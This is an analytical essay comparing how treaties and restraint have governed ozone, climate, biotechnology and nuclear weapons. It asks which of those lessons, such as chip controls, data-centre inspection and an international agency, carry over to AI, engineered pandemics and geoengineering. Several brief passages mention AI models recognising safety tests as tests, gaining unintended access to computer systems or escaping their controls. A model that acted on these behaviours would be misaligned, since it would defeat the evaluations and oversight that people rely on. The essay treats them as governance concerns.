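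Even so, the Collingridge dilemma suggests that holding back on mirror bacteria is easier now than it would be later, because no patients, companies or armies depend on them yet. The writer Paul Scharre makes a similar argument about weapons in a book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. States may agree to ban a weapon they do not yet own because its military value is uncertain and they want to avoid an arms race. Governments banned lasers designed to blind people on this basis in 1995.

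Scharre also notes that, conversely, states may not grasp how terrible a weapon is until they see it used. Mirror life has caused no visible damage comparable to the Antarctic ozone hole, so the case for restraint depends on trusting an argument about immunology. Restraint has also required little sacrifice so far, because nobody is close to building a mirror bacterium. It will be tested when a laboratory could build one and expects to win a prize or a patent for it.

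### The four cases compared

| Case | Who had to hold back | Cost of stopping | Visibility of harm | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying gases | A few dozen producers, then every government | Low | High after 1985, from measurements over Antarctica | Ready within a few years |
| Greenhouse gases | Every government and billions of users | High, though falling | Gradual, and hard to trace to any emitter | Good for electricity and cars, weaker for steel, cement and aircraft |
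| Recombinant DNA | A small number of laboratories | Months of delay for a pause; very high for a permanent ban | None | Weakened bacteria and safer laboratories |
| Mirror bacteria | A few research groups | Low at present | None, and the first sign might come too late | Mirror molecules made without living cells |

Visible harm seems to influence restraint less than one might expect. Biologists twice held back without any visible harm, while decades of measured warming have not produced comparable restraint on fossil fuels. The difficulty of stopping fits the results better, and it depends heavily on substitutes. Few people wanted CFCs for their own sake, and most researchers who wanted recombinant DNA could do their experiments in weakened bacteria.

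With only four cases, the causes are hard to separate. Ozone and climate differ in every column of the table, so comparing only those two cannot show whether cost or the number of actors mattered more. HFCs narrow the possibilities somewhat, since their harm is as gradual and hard to trace as that of carbon dioxide, yet governments agreed to cut them. Like CFCs, HFCs have few producers and affordable replacements.

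All of these conditions can change. Since the Kyoto Protocol, cheaper solar power has lowered the cost of cutting emissions. As tools for synthetic biology get cheaper, more groups will probably be able to try to build a mirror cell.

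## What comparisons across many treaties show

Historians tend to write about treaties with remarkable results, such as saving the ozone layer or failing to stop a secret weapons programme. Countries have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, and most have no case history. Someone who knows only the famous ones cannot tell whether the Montreal Protocol is typical or a lucky exception, so some researchers compare many treaties at once.

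These comparisons can mislead too, because countries choose which treaties to join. Suppose 90 of 100 countries have no interest in a weapon and sign a ban on it. The other ten want it and stay out, and five of them build it. No member then has the weapon and half the outsiders do, yet the ban has changed nothing. The ban on cluster munitions shows part of this pattern. Wan, Tefera and colleagues report in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that it has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have both openly used the weapons.

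### A synthesis of 224 studies

The broadest comparison so far is by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty among more than two countries. The search covered 11 databases and 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, and it turned up 224 studies. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to an interview with a co-author, Mathieu Poirier, in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

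The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted each result to a common scale, the Z-statistic. Z is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty seems to have cut child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, Z is 2, just above the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

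Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including increases in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, since breaking them has few consequences. By contrast, one of the largest benefits in any study of social outcomes was a fall in child labour linked to a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

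Hoffman and his colleagues also compared four features of treaty design: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Enforcement procedures let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific penalty, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only these procedures were associated with better results. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without them. The team had at least planned its comparisons of policy areas and enforcement before seeing the results, in the protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*.

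The finding on enforcement agrees with the case histories of pollution treaties. Members of the Montreal Protocol could restrict trade with non-members, while a country could escape the Kyoto Protocol's penalty by leaving. But self-selection also affects enforcement clauses. Governments more readily accept penalties for breaking a promise they expect to keep, so treaties with penalties might have done better even if nobody had ever applied one.

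### How much the synthesis proves

The title of the 2022 paper is stronger than its evidence. A study may find no significant effect because the treaty failed or because there was too little data to detect a success. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many treaties outside trade and finance have "either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". The difference matters to a government deciding whether to negotiate a new treaty.

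The common scale may also favour trade treaties, because economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers who study weapons programmes have a few dozen cases, many of them secret. A study with four times as many observations typically has half the standard error and so twice the Z-statistic, even if the treaty's effect is the same.

Security treaties are particularly hard to study this way because the method needs many countries both inside and outside the treaty, and an outcome that happens often enough to count. The Chemical Weapons Convention has too few non-members for a useful comparison. The review did not cover agreements between two countries, such as SALT I and New START, so its result for security treaties is weak evidence about the kind of agreement that matters most for nuclear war.

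Treaties can also help countries that never join. The prospect of rules led DuPont to develop substitutes for CFCs, which any country could then buy. If non-members improve along with members, comparing the two groups will understate the treaty's effect. This problem is worst for treaties on global dangers, because these treaties are meant to protect everyone.

The finding that oversight makes no difference seems at odds with the history of chemical disarmament, in which inspectors played a large part. The two may differ because "oversight" covers very different things, from committees that read governments' reports on children's rights to inspectors at weapons plants. The average effect of such different kinds of oversight is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

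According to Democracy Without Borders, treaties had their largest effects around the time of signing, much smaller effects at ratification, and none when they came into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that treaties work less through law than through the negotiations, which bring officials together and attract publicity. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if governments signed treaties when they were already changing their policies and the treaties had no effect of their own.

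### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

Researchers have examined this problem of self-selection most carefully for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Most members might never have built a bomb anyway, so the treaty may not be the reason for its apparent success. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

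CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three types of treaty member. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of civilian nuclear technology, and were then held back by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In the third type, one government joined and a later one regretted it but could not leave without alarming powerful countries. The treaty restrained only the second and third types. All three look the same in the data, and a country of the second or third type has an incentive to present itself as the first.

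South Africa decided to scrap its six nuclear bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. A simple comparison would misleadingly count it as a success for the treaty, because it is a member without nuclear weapons.

Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for self-selection by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, based on what they could observe about it. They then paired members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join and were similar in other ways. A difference in later behaviour within these pairs is better evidence of the treaty's effect than a difference between members and non-members in general.

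One study estimated that the chance of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and 1.14% inside it, a reduction of about 83%. Among 100 similar countries, six or seven would pursue the bomb in a typical year without the treaty, compared with about one with it.

Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, and leaders hide the most important one, which is how much they want a bomb. If the countries that joined were secretly less interested than the ones they were paired with, the comparison would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to reverse their result, and found that it would have to be quite large. CSIS calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but thinks the question may be "fundamentally unidentified",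 a term the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use for causal questions that the available data can never settle.

The estimate is so large that the treaty very likely had some effect, though the true reduction could well be smaller than 83%. The data also end in 2000, before North Korea left the treaty and long before the United States and Israel bombed safeguarded sites in Iran. OpenCanada reports that after the 2026 review conference failed, its president warned that even cornerstones can "succumb to erosion". The treaty might restrain countries less than it did in 1990 if they come to doubt that it protects them.

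### Eighty years of arms control

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements. In April 2026 about 60 researchers, students and arms control professionals spent two days analysing its data, and the centre published some of the results as short articles. These counts are useful but deserve less weight than a peer-reviewed study.

Wan and colleagues sorted the agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has the right to check what states are doing. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40% of the agreements.

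That share is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a minor regional declaration the same as the Chemical Weapons Convention. A ban on a weapon that few armies want may also work without inspectors. The figure is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory that inspection can harm a state's security more than the agreement helps it, but also with diplomats not trying to negotiate inspections.

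States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has since expired, and the INF Treaty ended before it. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification requires an unusual political moment, when rivals trust each other somewhat but still have a great deal to lose from hidden cheating.

The 1990s cluster supports this, since the Cold War had just ended, but it is only one case. States may also have made fewer agreements after 2000 partly because they had already dealt with the easier subjects. The number of new agreements is also a poor measure of how much verification exists, because inspectors still visit chemical factories and nuclear plants under treaties from the last century. The verification lost so far has mainly been of limits between the United States and Russia.

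In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) used the same database to study why states sign agreements but fail to ratify them. Ratification is usually the step that makes a treaty binding, and the team describes signing as an easy way to show support for a norm. In their data, 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, a quarter of its signatories, though UN records now list 25. They tested whether the gap between signing and ratifying depended on how many means of verification an agreement has, whether it has provisions for disputes and compliance, and whether it has two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. If anything, agreements with more verification had a slightly smaller gap.

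This is mildly encouraging for supporters of strict inspection, but the data include only agreements that states concluded. They leave out the Baruch Plan and the 2001 protocol on biological weapons, which both failed partly because of disputes over inspection. Andersson Sundén's team suspects that domestic politics explains the gap. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The team bases this explanation on individual cases and earlier research rather than on the database.

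### Catastrophes that did not happen

No one can show from these datasets that a treaty prevented a global catastrophe. Fuhrmann and Lupu measured how often countries pursued nuclear weapons, not how likely a nuclear war was. Fewer nuclear powers probably means fewer ways for a war to start, but their result can't be used to estimate the change in the risk of war. It also doesn't apply to the American and Russian arsenals, which could do the most damage.

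More years of data would help little. The 81 years without nuclear war barely distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, so the record could look almost the same whether a treaty halved the risk or had no effect. A long peace therefore cannot show by itself that a treaty worked.

### Rivalry among the great powers

Another approach is to compare how governments responded to a danger. Researchers can observe these responses whether or not a catastrophe followed. The political scientist Nathan Sears took this approach in his doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto to explain why great powers so often fail to treat threats to humanity as such. One of his cases was the attempt in the 1940s to put atomic energy under international control. He argued that when great powers fear each other, each sees a dangerous technology mainly as a question of national security, and seeks protection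 from its rival instead of joining it against the common danger.

The failure of 1946 fits this well, and so does the cluster of verified agreements after the Cold War. The NPT of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 fit less well, because the United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they agreed on them. But the NPT mostly restrained other countries, and the convention banned weapons that the American government had decided it did not need. Rivalry may therefore block agreement mainly when a technology promises one side an advantage over the other, and the ozone treaty of 1987 involved no such advantage.

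Unlike the system of sovereign states, which is Uchaev and Kvartalnov's explanation, rivalry rises and falls, so it could explain why talks fail in one decade and succeed in the next. But the reasoning can become circular if researchers call a rivalry mild because an agreement followed. There are also few cases, and the same two countries dominate many of them.

Sears had already proposed a remedy in *Existential security* (2020). He argued that thinking in terms of national security could make threats to human survival worse, and that governments should adopt a policy of "existential security" to protect humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with raising a question that researchers on existential risk had mostly ignored, but they doubt that the policy is safe. Their criticism mostly doesn't apply to his account of rivalry.

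Hobson and Corry object, first, that "humanity" is not one actor with one interest. Speaking for all of it can hide that some people create most of the danger while others are more exposed to it. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers can end when a threat does, but a risk may never go away, so measures against it could spread without limit. They see Bostrom's proposal for worldwide surveillance as an example. Finally, they fear that deciding what protecting humanity requires would fall to "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states.

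The NPT partly supports this fear, because it lets five countries keep the weapons it denies to everyone else. By Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures, it may also have kept many countries from seeking the bomb, so an unequal treaty can still reduce a danger. But a treaty can also protect people without such inequality. Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries hold as many seats as rich ones on the committee that runs its fund.

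## Which governance lessons transfer from one risk to another

A governance lesson transfers from one risk to another when the condition that made the original policy work also holds for the new risk. For example, trade limits helped the ozone treaty spread because members lost little by not trading in CFCs, but countries would lose a lot by not trading in fossil fuels. Most of the literature on such transfers concerns AI, and most of the lessons it draws come from nuclear history.

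### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI, and groups them into four problem areas. Works in one area, the early development of a new technology, look at cases such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret, which had limited success at best. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its heavy security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until the last moment, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time for it.

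Other works concern strategy between rival states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state would hesitate to seek dominance through AI because its rivals could attack its data centres. Many of the rest propose international institutions and agreements. The newest area is safety regulation within a country. It borrows from nuclear power, where an operator must show that certain risks are below a set limit, and from the laws that decide who pays for a nuclear accident.

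Hatz argues that an analogy between AI and nuclear weapons can be useful without supplying a template, in reply to the common objection that the two differ too much for such borrowing. People can use the analogy to find concepts such as deterrence, avoid repeating failed policies, and take a wider range of options seriously. In 1946 American officials proposed giving an international authority control of the world's uranium, so a proposal for international control of AI chips at least has a precedent.

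This defence works better for concepts and options than for warnings. Hatz argues that differences between the technologies can make a warning more useful, which is true when someone wants to copy a policy that depends on a condition that is now missing. But a past failure is a warning only where its cause is present again. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work Hatz reviewed, infer from the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That warning applies if the United States is far ahead of China, but much less if the two are close.

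*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) makes the critics' case in more detail. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. No clear line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design a poison. Reactors and centrifuges are fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, but very little can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into limiting what states do with AI. They cite the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, and the Outer Space Treaty, which makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space.

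The objection about copying is the strongest. The line between civil and military nuclear work is less clear than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Governments can also control privately owned technology, as they did when they regulated the companies that made CFCs. The number of companies matters more than whether they are private, and far fewer firms build the most capable AI models than build notable ones.

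### Controlling a scarce physical input

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Whoever controls these materials can prevent new bombs even if the design is widely known. Controlling materials can work for another risk if it also depends on an input that few suppliers make, that inspectors can find and count, and that has no substitute.

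Advanced chips meet part of this condition. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Klyman and Piliero doubt most of the nuclear analogy but accept this part.

Chips differ from uranium in other ways too. According to Hatz, Girish Sastry and colleagues, who made a detailed case for governing AI through chips, acknowledged two of these differences. First, chips emit no radiation, so they are harder to detect. Second, anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can use the model without training it. People can also use chips remotely, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese firms rent computing power in foreign data centres. Better training methods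 reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability, so any limit would have to get stricter over time.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes these controls as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, but they have been much less strict in practice than that suggests. Records released by a congressional committee in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 AI chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that sellers had asked to send. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that it is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China.

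In mid-November the department also restricted shipments to Southeast Asian countries where Chinese firms had been renting computing power. The rule exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to the news site Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four more bills, one of which would make companies track their chips to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its own tracking technology.

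The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-led with the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi, argues that controls like these have not effectively limited the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its contributors include people from Alibaba and Tencent, which would gain from looser controls. The evidence of smuggling and renting partly supports the criticism, but does not show how far China would have got with unlimited chips. The larger difference from nuclear safeguards is political, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept audits of their own material, whereas China has not agreed to the controls and Washington can change them alone.

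For engineered pandemics, the nearest equivalent to uranium is synthetic DNA, which researchers order from commercial suppliers. Since 2009 a group of large suppliers has voluntarily screened orders for sequences from dangerous organisms. This is a useful barrier, but because a virus copies itself, there is no minimum quantity to guard as there is with uranium, and a single missed order could be enough. Screening also protects people only if careless suppliers do it too, and some laboratories can now make their own DNA with benchtop machines.

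Solar geoengineering does not need a rare material, since sulphur dioxide, the usual candidate for spraying, is a common pollutant. But a large programme would need a fleet of aircraft that can carry heavy loads to an altitude of around 20 kilometres. No such fleet exists and few companies could build one, which gives governments some leverage.

### Inspection

Inspection helps when inspectors can detect violations without learning secrets that would endanger the country they visit. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that AI could meet this condition if an agreement covered the training of large models on specialised chips.

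Baker first compared the systems for verifying limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, on American and Russian arsenals, and on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind had no known major failure, although few states had seriously tried to cheat. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most notably in Iraq. He then asked whether states had ever accepted anything as difficult as the main obstacles he expected for AI.

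Nearly all governments have disclosed their nuclear power sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases, which suggests that any reluctance to reveal the locations of data centres could be overcome. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less. International nuclear inspectors also started without precedents, beginning with research reactors and only later covering all the nuclear facilities in a country. Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties would be manageable if researchers first developed secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and if states set up a limited system that they could expand quickly.

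This is a good argument against calling AI inspections impossible, but it is weaker evidence that states would agree to them, since a government might accept each burden separately and still refuse all of them together. Baker himself expects governments to be less willing to accept the burdens of inspections while they treat AI risk as a fairly low priority.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how the checks might work. States would declare what their large data centres were doing. Inspectors would test those declarations and also look for data centres that nobody had declared. The paper proposes six methods:

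- Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips have run.
- Devices on the cables between chips compare the traffic with the declared work.
- Trusted chips repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the result matches, while power meters help to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
- Whistleblower programmes protect and reward staff who report violations.
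- Inspectors interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- National intelligence agencies search for violations on their own.

The last three could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear. States could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Many of the devices have not been built or tested, and the paper was a working draft that had not gone through formal peer review.

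Baker and colleagues describe the six methods as largely independent, so that each could make up for failures in the others. If each method missed 30% of violations, independently of the others, all six would miss only 0.07%. But a secret data centre with smuggled chips and loyal staff could defeat several at once. If one violation in twenty escaped all six this way, the system would miss about 5%, however well the methods caught the rest.

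Other proposals rely on simpler measures. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites the START treaty as a precedent for having inspectors jointly monitor the entrances of data centres, so that nobody can secretly add or remove chips. It considers this highly feasible within two years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would make owners switch off any AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and let inspectors confirm that the chips stayed off. Owners would then gain nothing by hiding how they used their chips, but the rule could also shut down harmless services if the verification technology was inadequate.

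Even perfect checks would confirm only that a state had kept to the agreed rule. Baker and colleagues point out that a model trained with less than a set amount of computing is not necessarily safe. Their methods also cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. AISI's hacking runs needed very little computing by comparison, so someone with a stolen copy of a capable model could do a great deal of damage without a project of that size.

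Engineered pathogens mostly don't meet the condition for inspection, for the same reasons that the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify. Solar geoengineering meets it better than any other risk considered here. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, satellites tracked its sulphur cloud around the world. A programme large enough to cool the planet noticeably would also be visible from space, and monitoring it would reveal few military secrets.

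### An international agency

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Supporters want such a body to set standards, do research, check compliance and help countries use AI safely. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Wasil and colleagues add that an agency would need excellent technical staff, who may prefer to work for one that also does inspiring research than for one that only polices others.

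Hatz found that most works on the idea also stress its limits. The nuclear agency has struggled to enforce its own rules. Software is harder to track than uranium, private companies do most AI development, and AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. AI may also change faster than an agency can respond. Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that governance has to work at "software speed" and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

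Speed seems the most serious of these objections. The nuclear agency took six years to strengthen its rules after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Weak enforcement is a less serious objection, because an agency that cannot punish anyone can still produce evidence for governments that can.

An agency also needs something to measure. The nuclear agency measures nuclear material in kilograms, and the best equivalent for AI would be chips, so the case for an AI agency depends heavily on the case for inspecting chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes pairing the agency with a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's safeguards. This would give countries a reason to let inspectors in, but it would work poorly on a country that could make its own advanced chips,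 as China aims to do.

Because no existing institution fits AI well, some researchers expect several overlapping bodies to govern it together. The nuclear model fits engineered pandemics worse than it fits AI, since nobody has found a quantity for biological inspectors to count. An agency for solar geoengineering could measure particles in the stratosphere fairly easily, but countries would first have to agree on how much cooling, if any, they wanted.

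### Restraint in return for benefits

A bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty can work if the leading countries have something valuable they can share without handing over the dangerous part, and if the other countries can do without that part.

In 2024 Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues proposed an "NPT+" for AI. As Hatz describes it, the agreement would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. It might need less intrusive monitoring than other proposals. Under Cullen O'Keefe's similar "Chips for Peace" plan, members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not take part.

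AI suits this bargain better than nuclear power does in one respect. A company can let foreign hospitals and schools use a model over the internet while keeping the weights on its own computers, whereas a country that buys a reactor also gains material and skills that could help it make a bomb. The receiving countries might still object that the company or its government could cut them off. They would also have less reason to accept restraint in exchange for access if they could use free alternatives, and Klyman and Piliero note that many openly available models are just one generation behind the best.

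The bargain would also do little about a race between the leaders. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that a similar AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Emery-Xu and colleagues also accept that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a familiar complaint about the nuclear treaty.

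Rivals might find it easier to exchange safety technology. Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Hatz's summary, Jeffrey Ding's study of such exchanges found that sharing complex technologies requires much more trust, because explaining how they work can expose sensitive information. A published method for testing AI models would therefore be easier to share than a safeguard built into one company's system.

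Health officials have tried to improve cooperation against natural pandemics by offering benefits in return. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu because foreign companies used them to make vaccines that it could not afford. In 2011 members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system in which companies that benefit from shared flu samples provide vaccines, money or other benefits in return. This rewards openness about natural outbreaks, but is unlikely to persuade a government to abandon a secret weapons programme. Richer countries could similarly offer money for adaptation or faster cuts in emissions to countries that refrain from solar geoengineering, but a country in a deadly heatwave might still prefer to use it.

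### Agreement on the science

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, four years before they adopted the climate convention. Its scientists assess published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it harder for them to dispute the findings afterwards. Emissions still rose for decades. Governments agreed the ozone treaty before scientists had proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. A shared assessment therefore seems helpful to negotiators but neither necessary nor sufficient. It helps most when researchers can study the danger using open data and finish their assessment before the facts change.

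AI has at least two counterparts to the climate panel. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed on the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance among governments. Governments must approve each line of the climate panel's summaries but not of the safety report, which makes the safety report quicker to produce but easier for a government to ignore.

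The condition holds only weakly for AI. Companies keep much of the important data to themselves. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in under three months, whereas a full climate assessment takes more than five years. Forecasters also did not converge on AI risk after four months of debate. Panels would probably make more progress on narrower questions, such as how to test whether a model can escape its controls, than on the probability of extinction.

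An open assessment of engineered pandemics has to leave out some of the most useful details, because publishing them could help an attacker. Much of the physics of solar geoengineering is open to study, but governments disagree on whether to assess the technology. In 2024 Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert group on it, then withdrew the proposal when countries could not agree.

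### What governments and companies have adopted

Some of these ideas had entered AI policy by late 2026, mostly in voluntary form. In 2023 Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels, which called for stronger security and safeguards for more capable models. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, the four-step scale that matches a laboratory's precautions to the microbes it handles. The comparison fails on timing, because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is about to handle, while a developer learns much of what a model can do only after training it, from tests that the model may recognise as tests. Anthropic also writes the levels, applies them and can change them.

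The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with leaders of six technology companies on 29 September, adds some outside scrutiny. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the process. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and are meant to stop models from gaining unintended access to computer systems. The accord is voluntary. It doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or require a common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The text allows for its measures to become law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

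On 3 December officials and the companies set the first deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor that a company chooses and pays is better than none, but differs greatly from a nuclear inspector, who works for an agency that other countries also control.

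In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine advanced AI models before their release. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The act draws more on product-safety law than on nuclear history.

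The United States and China agreed in September to set up an AI safety channel and to meet by November for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides wanted to warn each other of serious incidents and share good practices for testing advanced models (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These modest aims need little inspection, which makes them more realistic than a limit on training.

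After the summit on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, China's news agency, reported only Xi's more general remark that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A ban on autonomous military decisions is a clear line, like a ban on using nuclear weapons, but it is harder to verify. Other countries would notice a nuclear explosion, but they could rarely tell whether an officer had thought about a computer's recommendation or simply approved it.

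Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", so it is hard to say what he has in mind. The dispute over chips continues, and the two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

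Some people in industry and politics want AI development to slow down or change course. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people could lose control of AI and called for a departure from the current "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by urging an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA reports both statements, and neither binds companies.

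| Measure | Binding? | Who checks compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI Safety Levels | No | Mainly the company |
| US chip export controls | Yes, on sellers under US law | The US government, with limited ability to track chips |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on companies offering models in the EU | EU regulators |
| White House accord | No | Auditors the companies hire, due by the end of 2026 |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Nobody |
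| US–China promise on military decisions | No, and not in writing | Nobody |
| Calls to slow or pause development | No | Nothing to check |

No binding international agreement limits the training of advanced AI, and the few binding rules come from individual governments or the EU. The table below shows the test applied to each of the five lessons.

| Lesson | Condition that made it work | Advanced AI | Engineered pandemics | Solar geoengineering |
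|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control a scarce input | Few suppliers, countable material and no substitute | Partly, for training on advanced chips; fails once people can copy a model | Weakly, because suppliers can screen DNA but a tiny amount may be enough | Partly, because sulphur is common but suitable aircraft are not |
| Inspect | Outsiders can detect violations without learning dangerous secrets | Not yet, though it may become possible for large data centres | Mostly fails | Holds |
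| Create an agency | States agree on a measurable task and act on the results | Not yet | Mostly fails | The task is measurable, but states have not agreed on one |
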